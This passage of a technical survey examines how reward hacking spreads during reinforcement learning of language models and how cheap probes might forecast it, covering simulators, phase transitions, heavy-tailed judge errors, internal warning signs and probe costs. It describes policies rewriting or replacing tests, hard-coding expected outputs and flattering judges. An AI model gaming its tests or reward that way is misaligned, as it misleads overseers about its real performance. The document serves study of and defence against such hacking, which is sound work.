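Those studies compared patterns that occurred at different frequencies under the same training settings. The eight-recipe test instead started every recipe from the same policy with the same hacking rate, so the starting rate could not explain any of the differences in onset.

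A policy that hacks less at the start can still be the first to reach a 50% hacking rate. Suppose each training step adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of hacking. A policy that starts at 5% has to gain 2.9 to reach 50%, which takes 147 steps at 0.02 per step. A policy that starts at 1% has to gain 4.6, but this takes only 92 steps at 0.05 per step. The starting rate is therefore informative when the policies' growth rates are similar, but can mislead when they differ enough.

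In a small exact example, Soubki and colleagues trained a toy policy that chose among 16 possible answers to each of 512 prompts, and gave some of the answers a trait that the reward ignored. With the same reward and starting frequency, the trait spread if it was positively correlated with answer quality and declined if the correlation was negative.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters, combines the two factors to predict which behaviours will grow during reinforcement learning. It uses how common each behaviour is beforehand, how large an advantage it has, and one constant fitted on a single run. This resembles the exposure score. The constant depends on the training setup, so the recipe would affect the prediction through it.

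The starting rate can also measure the wrong behaviour. With the lazy loophole, many answers passed only the examples because they were incorrect attempts at a solution. Programs that plainly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated training. Counting every answer that passed only the examples would have given a high starting rate made up mostly of incorrect attempts. These resemble the wrong programs that Zhang's policy never learned to exploit.

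SimHack can help find the prompts from which hacking spreads. Deng and colleagues ranked the prompts by how strongly the additive coefficients carried hacking from each one to the others. For the top-ranked problem, they show an answer that returns fixed values for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else. Counting hacks per prompt would have put a different set of prompts at the top. The ranking comes from completed runs, but a team could use it to repair the top-ranked prompts before the next run.

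### Which behaviours training favours

SimHack forecasts how behaviours spread but doesn't explain why some have an advantage. The Price equation that Soubki and colleagues use comes closer to explaining this, but it accounts only for updates that have already happened, whereas SimHack learns typical updates from the reference runs.

*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring training pressures called Trait Selection Decomposition. It is meant to help developers change what causes an unwanted trait to spread, instead of only suppressing the trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what will earn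 a high score.

*Physics of RL* explores the same idea with a toy model. Reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate if the training is varied enough. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot.

A rough calculation shows why the variety of environments could matter. In Geodesic's toy policy, described earlier, the wait before a rare behaviour takes off is inversely proportional to its starting frequency. Suppose a trick that works in only one environment starts at 1%, and a general reward-seeking strategy starts at 0.01%. In a run with a single environment, the trick takes off 100 times sooner. If the run rotates through D environments, the trick takes D times as long because it earns rewards in only one step out of D. The general strategy earns rewards at every step, so it takes off first once there are more than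 100 environments. If the general strategy started ten times rarer, this threshold would be ten times higher, so a plot of the threshold against the strategy's starting frequency is a straight line on logarithmic scales.

If this holds for real training, a probe on a handful of environments could identify the wrong exploit even with perfect measurements, because the narrow tricks that dominate in the probe would lose out to the general strategy in the full run. SimHack doesn't test this, because all the problems in a run share one loophole.

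### What would change with a learned judge

The exploits in these experiments are much easier to define than most flaws in a judge. A program can check whether an answer tampers with its tests, but it can't reliably tell whether an essay is flattering the judge. SimHack requires every answer in the reference runs to be labeled in this way. If the detector misses a new exploit, the simulator counts those answers as "correct" or "other" and learns the wrong dynamics.

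The three categories would also need to change. Under the overwrite loophole, even a working solution counts as a hack if it includes harmful tests. With a judge that rewards self-praise, both good and bad answers can contain the praise, and the two cases have different consequences for quality. The method allows any number of categories, so a team could use four by dividing good and bad answers into those with and without the praise. It would then need a gold measure of quality as well as a detector for the praise. Categorizing answers by length would be harder still, because length varies continuously and the judge's preference may differ between ranges.

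The learned coefficients belong to particular prompts, so the fitted simulator cannot make forecasts for prompts that were absent from the reference runs. A team that adds new data has to run the small model again. Every forecast in the main test also concerned the same loophole as the reference runs. In one other case, the researchers fitted SimHack to five small runs with the lazy loophole and simulated the larger model with that same loophole. They did not fit it to one loophole and forecast another, which a team would have to do if its new judge had flaws that the old one lacked.

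## Exploitation that begins after the probe has ended

SimHack learns from complete runs of a small model. A team with only a short probe may see no exploitation of the judge throughout the probe, and then has to decide whether that result is evidence about step 500.

### Curves that continued as predicted

The best evidence that early training can predict late training comes from mathematics. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the curve

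R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R is the pass rate, R₀ is its starting value and C is the compute spent so far. A is the level at which the curve flattens out, C_mid is the compute at which half the gain has been reached, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. For a model with 8 billion parameters trained for 100,000 GPU-hours, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 closely matched the rest of the run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours predicted the run up to 45,000.

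The predicted score was the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out of training, with automatic checkers comparing final answers. The same kind of checker supplied the training reward, so this was a proxy score on fresh prompts, and the study had no separate gold measure. The gains were probably real, because a checker of definite answers is much closer to a gold measure than a learned judge is, and results on a separate competition exam also rose. An equally accurate forecast would mean much less with a learned judge, because the proxy score usually keeps rising even when a run is going wrong.

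The formula also cannot forecast a decline, because whenever A is above R₀ the curve can only rise. The curve's shape matters greatly even for forecasting gains. When Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the same first half of the long run, it predicted an eventual pass rate of 100%, whereas the sigmoid predicted 64.5% and the run levelled off near 65%.

The extrapolation was also easier than the doubling of compute suggests. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000, so the test showed that a nearly flat curve continued to flatten. A probe of a few dozen steps is a much weaker basis for extrapolation. Khatri and colleagues left the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of their fits because early training was noisier and followed a different pattern. In most of their runs that period lasted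 about 1,000 steps, so the whole probe would fall within the part they discarded.

Their less stable recipes had problems that may not show up in the curve. One recipe based on GRPO broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, as the policy's answers grew longer and more of them hit the length limit. At their usual batch size, training typically became unstable once 10–15% of answers were cut off, and this share was a better warning sign than the pass rate. In runs with small batches, results on outside benchmarks stalled while the held-out pass rate was still rising. The stall was not necessarily due to exploitation, but a team that watched only the fitted score would have missed it.

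Other attempts at forecasting also target the reward. Reflection AI derives a rule in which reward rises in proportion to the spread of rewards within each group of answers. The reward levels off once no spread remains, near the share of prompts that the policy can solve in at least one of several attempts. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) had language models forecast the rest of training logs from their early part, including logs of 150 reinforcement learning runs from public projects. In one group of 30 PPO runs, every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro significantly underestimated the final rewards. Gao and colleagues' formulas also underestimated proxy scores. None of this work forecasts a gold score that falls while the reward rises.

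### Policies that changed abruptly

The standard warning against relying on smooth trends comes from *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), which predates most reinforcement learning on language models. They trained small control policies in four simulated environments: road traffic, epidemic response, insulin dosing and an Atari game. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards and compared each with the true objective. Their main experiment varied the policy's parameter count by two to four orders of magnitude.

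Larger policies tended to earn more proxy reward and less true reward. True reward fell for five of the nine proxies, and for four of them it fell suddenly, with a visible change in behaviour at some model size. Pan and colleagues call these changes phase transitions.

In one traffic task, the policy controlled cars that had to merge onto a busy highway. The true objective was to shorten the average commute, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged, which slightly slowed the other traffic, while larger ones stopped their cars on the ramp. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 19 highway cars slow from 20 to 18 metres per second to let one car in, so that all 20 travel at 18. If the merging car stops instead, the average speed is (19 × 20 + 0)/20 = 19, so the proxy is higher even though one commuter never arrives. Of the 23 policies for this task that could be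 clearly labelled by their true reward, 7 were problematic. A network with one layer of four hidden units was good enough to serve as the trusted example.

Someone who tested only small policies would have seen nothing wrong. Pan and colleagues conclude that extrapolating trends is not enough to ensure safety. The transitions they found occurred as the policy grew, not as a single policy trained for longer. When they varied training time in the Atari game, the proxy and true rewards first rose together, and then the true reward declined. Their result is therefore most relevant to probes that use a smaller model.

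They also measured the correlation between proxy and true reward in two groups of policies: those less than 1% of the way through training and those with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was usually positive in both groups, even where the true reward later fell. The highway task was the exception, with a negative correlation, so an early check could have flagged that proxy.

Language models can change direction within a single run. *From Rebound to Remedy* trained two models, with 3 and 4 billion parameters, on problems with much the same overwrite loophole as in the SimHack experiments. Both went through three phases in each of five repetitions:

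| Steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | The policy often rewrites the tests, but its own code fails the new ones |
| 10–25 | It mostly tries to solve the problems, with limited success |
| After about 25 | It replaces the tests with print statements, which always pass |

A probe that stopped at step 20 would show cheating in decline. The decline lasted only when the model earned enough reward by solving problems honestly. On easier problems, the 4-billion-parameter model kept doing so and never returned to cheating, but the other model solved fewer and did return. Cheating returned sooner when the researchers set a lower limit on how many correct answers could count towards each update. A team that sees an exploit fade during a probe should therefore check how often the policy earns its reward honestly, because fading is weak evidence against later exploitation if honest reward is rare.

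The measured score may also look good because it doesn't cover the problem. In the four test environments of *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, ordinary performance sometimes held steady or improved while a hidden shortcut spread. Khalifa and colleagues tested their puzzle-trained models on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems. Qwen3-8B cheated on HumanEval at a rate of 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. It hard-coded the answers to visible tests, although it had practised a different exploit, overriding the checker.

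Some apparent jumps are smooth growth that a probe cannot resolve. While a behaviour is rare and its advantage constant, Reflection AI's equation gives the same long wait and late take-off as Geodesic's toy policy. Suppose an exploit starts in 0.1% of answers and is due to take off at step 300:

| Step | Frequency |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 60 | 0.13% |
| 150 | 0.20% |
| 240 | 0.50% |
| 270 | 1.0% |
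| 294 | 5.0% |

At 256 answers per step, a 60-step probe would produce about 8 exploits in its first half and 9 in its second, a difference too small to distinguish from no growth. Yet under the same equation, the exploit later goes from 1% of answers to dominance in about 30 steps. For a forecaster, having enough exploits in the early readings to measure growth matters more than whether the change is truly abrupt.

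### When the judge's errors have heavy tails

In the cases so far, a policy has to move some distance before quality suffers. But *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the judge's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can obtain an enormous proxy score with no gain in quality while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy in KL divergence. Heavy-tailed means that the chance of an error larger than t shrinks more slowly than e^(−at) for any a > 0.

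The argument runs as follows.

1. Write the proxy score as true quality plus an error, and suppose the error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed.
2. Choose a high threshold t. Change the policy so that answers scoring above t make up a share c/t of its output, where c is a constant, and leave everything else in proportion.
3. Those answers add at least (c/t) × t = c to the average proxy score, no matter how high t is.
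4. The change costs at most about (c/t) × log(1/p) nats, where p is the original chance of a score above t. With a heavy tail, log(1/p) grows more slowly than t, so the cost shrinks towards zero as t rises.
5. If true quality is not itself heavy-tailed, a policy at almost zero KL must have almost the same average quality as before.

As an example, let the chance that a judge overrates an answer by more than t points be 1/t³, and take c = 2.

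| Threshold t | Share of answers above it | Rise in average proxy score | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20% | 2.7 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 2% | 3.0 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 3.0 | 0.027 |
| 10,000 | 0.02% | 3.0 | 0.004 |

If the chance were e^(−t) instead, the same change would require about 2 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and higher thresholds would not reduce that amount.

The policy in the second row of the table is closer to the starting policy than best-of-2 sampling, which is 0.19 nats away. But a best-of-n probe would hardly ever find it. The starting policy produces an answer overrated by more than 100 points once in a million samples. A best-of-64 probe on 1,000 prompts draws 64,000 answers, so it has about a 6% chance of including one. The winner among 64 answers usually comes from the top few percent of the distribution, where a heavy-tailed judge and a light-tailed one can look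 alike. A healthy gold-score curve at small n therefore gives almost no information about the tail.

The theorem shows that such a policy exists, not that training will find it. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that ordinary training raises the reward and the KL together. They note that the problem cannot occur with a bounded score, such as a judge's grade from 0 to 1. GRPO also limits the influence of a single extreme score by dividing by the standard deviation.

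They also looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with the larger reward model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. Because sampling explores the extremes poorly, they also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored only a couple of points above average, and the chat model would almost never write it. A policy that used it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chat model and gain less than 0.03 points.

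These measurements cover the whole score, not the error alone, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. They make the heavy-tailed case look unlikely for those two models, but light tails do not make a judge safe. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. They think independence fails in practice, which would explain why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall.

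In the paper's counterexample, quality follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The judge scores an answer perfectly if its quality is more than 1 away from the mean, and adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of all other answers. The judge's errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality, but the very highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers that received large positive noise.

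A modest best-of-n probe would catch this flaw, because average quality falls from about 0.74 among answers that score above 1 to 0.34 among those that score above 3, roughly the top 5%. A probe's samples can reveal errors that depend on quality, but a heavy tail may lie entirely beyond their range. To test for a heavy tail, a team would do better to search directly for overrated answers, as Kwa and colleagues did, than to raise n from 16 to 64.

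### Asking the policy what the judge will accept

A model may change internally before its behaviour changes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, points out that transitions inside a model and in its behaviour need not happen at the same time. If the internal change comes first, a team could look for it at the end of a short run.

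Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) report such an early sign in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct with GRPO on programming problems. They used an incomplete set of tests with three known loopholes as the judge and a complete set as the gold measure. They count an answer as a hack if it scores at least 80% on the incomplete tests and under 10% on the complete ones. Onset is the first point where at least a quarter of answers are hacks in two consecutive evaluations.

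At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the policy the same problems with proposed solutions and asked three questions about each pair: whether the solution is correct, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass while failing the task. Two other language models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The PRIME score, named after the paper's title, is the share of known hacks for which all three replies earn at least 4.

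The ability to judge correctness crossed the 0.25 threshold at about step 27, followed by the ability to predict the tests' verdict at step 47 and the ability to explain the exploit at step 103. The PRIME score reached 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. The gold pass rate peaked at 49% at about step 100, then fell to 12%.

Beigi and colleagues then took 200 checkpoints from before onset and grouped them by PRIME score and current hack rate. The table gives the hack rate 20 steps later:

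| PRIME score | Under 5% hacks now | Middle group | 15–30% hacks now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Middle | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

A policy that hardly hacked but had a high PRIME score went on to hack more than a policy with a low score that already had a hack rate of 15–30%. The score also gave a rough estimate of the time until hacking began, which was about 20 steps at a score of 0.55, 40 steps at 0.35, and more than 60 at 0.15.

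The table controls for the current hack rate but not for how fast that rate is rising. If two policies both hack 4% of the time, the one whose rate has just doubled is at greater risk, and it may also explain hacks better because it has been writing them. A fair test would compare the PRIME score with a simple trend in the hack rate. Some evidence suggests that the score reflects more than a side effect of hacking. When the team removed the corresponding directions from the model's internal activations, the hack rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding fell only from 61% to 59%. By contrast, the internal "shortcut" signal in *From Rebound to Remedy* separated hacks from other answers very well but rose along with hacking rather than before it.

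A high score does not mean that hacking will follow, either. Beigi and colleagues took a policy that was already hacking and replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones. Its hack rate fell from 40% to 3%, while its PRIME score barely changed. When they restored the flawed tests, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 the first time. The score measures whether the policy can work out how to exploit this kind of judge, but whether it will do so depends on the judge still having a flaw and on the reward for exploiting it.

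Asking these questions at the end of a probe could therefore help it detect exploitation further ahead, but probably not by much. At step 60, the policy could predict the tests' verdict but not yet explain the exploits, so the PRIME score was probably still near its baseline of about 0.15. A score that low indicates only that onset is more than 60 steps away. A probe would have had to run for about 124 steps to get the 40-step warning. In Wang and colleagues' self-praise runs, onset came much later, so the warning would have come far too late for a short probe. The policy's ability to predict the verdict rose more than 100 steps before hacking and would be a more useful sign, but nobody has shown that it forecasts hacking on its own.

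The method also needs a collection of known hacks and a gold measure to confirm them, so, like exposure, it covers only flaws the team already knows about. Beigi and colleagues tested it only on code, where hacks have definite mechanisms that can be described. A judge's bias toward flattery or length may be harder to express in such questions.

Policy size again makes a large difference. After the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a PRIME score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, compared with 0.62 and 48% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.78 and 65% for a 14-billion-parameter model. Three sizes are too few to show whether there is a true threshold, and the smallest model might have begun hacking with more training. But a team that probed this judge with only the smallest model would have missed both the hacking seen in the larger models and its early sign.

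## What probes cost beside a full training run

Some of the exploits in the last section appeared only in larger policies, or after more training than a short probe includes. A team can extend its probe to catch them, but beyond some point the probe costs more than the mistake it might prevent.

A probe requires resources for up to three steps: generating answers, running the judge on them, and obtaining gold scores. A probe that trains the policy also needs compute for the weight updates.

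### Which part costs most

When people supply the gold scores, their time usually costs more than all the computing. Wang and colleagues considered it infeasible to have people rate answers throughout training. In Prime Intellect's keyword experiments, by contrast, a program checks whether a story contains a word. A 100-step run with the 1-billion-parameter model took 30 minutes and cost $0.64, or about 5 cents per thousand answers. If a careful human rating takes ten minutes at $30 an hour, it costs $5, as much as about eight of those runs.

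When an automatic check provides the gold scores, they take almost no compute, and the total depends mainly on the sizes of the policy and the judge. A model needs roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it reads or writes. In CHERRL, each 27-billion-parameter judge therefore did about seven times as much arithmetic to read an answer as the 4-billion-parameter policy did to write it, and there were two judges. The difference in GPU time is smaller, because a GPU can process all the tokens of a finished text at once but has to write new ones in sequence. A judge that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict loses much of that advantage. A reward model that outputs only a number and is no larger than the policy usually takes less compute to run than the policy.

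If a stronger model supplies the gold scores, their cost depends mostly on how many answers it scores. In CHERRL, the clean judge graded every training answer, so the gold scores cost about as much as the judging. A team that needs gold scores only for the few answers its judges select can afford a much more expensive gold model.

### What the studies spent

The GPU-hours in this table come from different kinds of GPU, so only figures within a row are roughly comparable. The GPUs can differ even within a row, as Lyu and colleagues ran their audits on a smaller GPU than they used for training.

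| Study | Cost of the probe | Cost of one full run |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Over 500,000 inferences to measure γ for one reward model | About 60,000 answers, if the policy wrote one per problem on each pass |
| Lyu and colleagues | 4,000 samples per starting policy and problem pool, plus 12 GPU-hours of audits | 4.8 GPU-hours on average |
| Deng and colleagues | 133 GPU-hours for ten small reference runs, plus about a million samples | 49 GPU-hours for the larger model |
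| Khatri and colleagues | 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours for a first test of a design choice | 100,000 GPU-hours for the longest run |

In the first row, the probe used several times as many answers as the training run it was meant to predict. The difference in compute is smaller, because sampling requires no weight updates and one set of answers can serve all 14 reward models. But each reward model still has to score all 512,000 answers (1,024 for each of 500 problems). Best-of-64 sampling needs only a sixteenth as many and predicted the PPO results almost as well for one of the two policies. The static benchmark that did at least as well as γ needs six scores per problem, or at most 3,000 per reward model, once someone has collected the answers.

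In the study by Lyu and colleagues, auditing a judge took 6,594 verdicts, one for each of 14 patterns on 471 problems, and auditing all the judges took 12 hours. The whole study took about 242 GPU-hours, most of it for the training runs that tested the forecasts. At this scale, a team could train against the judge and look at the result instead of auditing it. Runs in which an exploit took over finished faster than average, in 2.7 hours, because the answers became shorter.

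The propensity sample is about 5% as large as one training run, but it would have to grow for a longer run. The fit puts onset at 281/x, where x is a pattern's exposure, so patterns with a tenth as much exposure would have time to take hold in a run ten times as long. Finding them reliably would take about ten times as many samples. The audit of the judge doesn't have to grow in the same way, since its size depends on the number of patterns and problems.

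SimHack's ten reference runs took only about 1.5% of the 9,000 A100 hours that Deng and colleagues spent on their 325 runs. They express the cost of screening M recipes as

C_ref + C_init + M·C_sim,

where C_ref is the cost of the reference runs, C_init is the cost of sampling the starting policy, and C_sim is the negligible cost of simulating one recipe. Training once with each recipe instead costs M times 49 GPU-hours. If C_init were zero, SimHack would be cheaper from the third recipe onwards.

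C_init may be the largest term, however. The larger model's runs produced roughly 1,000 answers per GPU-hour, including the weight updates. If generation took a fifth of the runs' time, a million answers would need about 200 GPU-hours, and SimHack would save compute only from the seventh recipe onwards. It would still take about a sixth of the roughly 1,960 GPU-hours needed for five real runs of each of the eight test recipes.

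### The cost of a large run

The longest run by Khatri and colleagues used 100,000 GPU-hours and is a useful benchmark for the compute that probes need. They note that reinforcement learning for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero used about as many GPU-hours on a different type of GPU, which was 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute.

The run used 100,000 GPU-hours over 7,400 steps, an average of 13.5 GPU-hours per step. A 60-step probe at that rate would take about 810 GPU-hours, or 0.8% of the run. The true figure is probably lower, because each step takes more compute as answers get longer. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found this increase in its own runs.

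The compute used by pilot runs adds up. Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, about four times as many as their longest run. They also tested forecasts on 16,000-hour runs by fitting a curve to the first 8,000 hours, so a team that stopped a run because of such a forecast would already have used half the run's GPU-hours.

Long runs also take calendar time. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, trained the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model in its Olmo 3.1 family for another three weeks with reinforcement learning. A failed run of that length would delay a release even if the compute were free.

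### A budget for five judges

Suppose a team has to choose among five judges. It draws 64 answers to each of 500 prompts, and all five judges score the same 32,000 answers. The team then obtains gold scores only for each judge's top-ranked answer to each prompt. Some judges will rank the same answer highest, so suppose there are three different top-ranked answers per prompt on average.

This section uses invented prices of 0.05 cents to generate an answer, 0.1 cents for a judge's verdict, 2 cents for a gold score from a stronger model, and $5 for a human rating. Automatic checks are free.

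| | One shared pool | A separate pool for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 32,000 ($16) | 160,000 ($80) |
| Judge verdicts | 160,000 ($160) | 160,000 ($160) |
| Gold scores needed | 1,500 | 2,500 |
| Total with an automatic check | $176 | $240 |
| Total with a stronger model as gold | $206 | $290 |
| Total with human raters | $7,676 | $12,740 |

Sharing the pool cuts the generation cost by 80%, which is only $64. With human raters, it saves a further $5,000 in ratings, because judges with separate pools would almost never select the same answer and so could not share ratings. Sharing also makes the comparison more precise. When two judges pick the same answer, the difference between them on that prompt is zero, whereas with separate pools one judge may have had better answers to choose from.

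These 1,500 gold scores are enough to rank the judges at n = 64. To measure how much each judge improves on the starting policy, the team also needs a baseline of one random answer per prompt, which takes at most 500 more gold scores. The pooled estimator from *WebGPT* gives the whole curve but needs a gold score for every answer with a nonzero weight, which means all 32,000 answers if the curve starts at n = 1. Scoring them all is easy with an automatic check and costs $640 with the stronger model, but it would cost $160,000 with human raters.

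### Why training pilots cannot share their answers

The same team could instead train briefly against each judge. All five pilots start from the same policy, so they could share the first batch of answers. After the first update the policies differ, and each pilot needs new answers from its own. Reweighting one policy's answers to stand in for another's works only while the two policies remain similar.

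The computing cost can still be modest. At the rate of Deng and colleagues' larger model, 60 steps take about 15 A100 hours. At a hypothetical $2 per GPU-hour, five such pilots would cost about $150, and having the judges score 76,800 answers would add $77. The total is about $230 before any gold scores, compared with $176 for the shared pool.

Repeating the pilots to average out random variation between runs raises the cost. Five pilots for each of five judges would cost about $1,150, and the gold measure would have to score separate answers from each of the 25 policies. Searching the logs for exploits adds very little to the cost. Wang and colleagues' log-reading agent used about 1.7 million tokens per run, at an average cost of 5 cents.

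### When a probe is worth its price

A probe is worth running when its cost is less than the chance that it changes the team's decision multiplied by the average loss avoided when it does. Even an accurate probe wastes money if its result cannot change the decision.

Suppose the full run costs $200,000, which is 100,000 GPU-hours at $2 each. The team thinks there is a 20% chance that its judge is exploitable enough to ruin the run. Suppose the probe misses 30% of exploitable judges and raises a false alarm for 15% of sound ones. After any alarm, the team spends $20,000 to repair the judge, and the repair always works.

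| Judge | Probe result | Probability | Saving from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitable | Alarm | 14% | $180,000 |
| Exploitable | No alarm | 6% | $0 |
| Sound | Alarm | 12% | −$20,000 |
| Sound | No alarm | 68% | $0 |

The probe changes the decision 26% of the time and saves about $87,700 on average when it does, so it is worth about $22,800. The team should pay for any version in the budget above that has these error rates, including the one with human raters.

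A probe's value depends on the starting assumptions. If only 2% of such judges were exploitable, the expected saving from correct alarms would be $2,520, while unnecessary repairs would cost $2,940. A team that acted on every alarm would lose money even if the probe were free. Monitoring during training also reduces a probe's value. If regular gold checks would let the team stop a bad run after a quarter of the budget, the loss would be $50,000 instead of $200,000, and the probe would be worth only $1,800. That would cover the cost of a probe that uses an automatic check or a stronger model, but not one that uses human raters. However, if an exploited model might reach users, the loss could be much larger than the cost of the compute.

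The error rates are the hardest inputs to find, because most of the studies report correlations or percentage errors. They can be calculated for Lyu and colleagues' exposure cutoff, which was tested on nine runs with held-out judges. It predicted all five cases of exploitation and raised one false alarm among the other four runs, for a miss rate of 0% and a false-alarm rate of 25%. If these rates were accurate, the probe in the example would be worth $32,000. With so few runs, however, the 95% confidence intervals extend to a miss rate of 52% and a false-alarm rate of 81%, and if both were that high, the probe would be worth about $4,300.

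When a team uses a probe to choose among several judges, the loss it avoids is the difference between the policy it would have trained without the probe and the one it trains after it. This difference can be very small, as it was among the nine good reward models of matching lineage in RewardBench 2.
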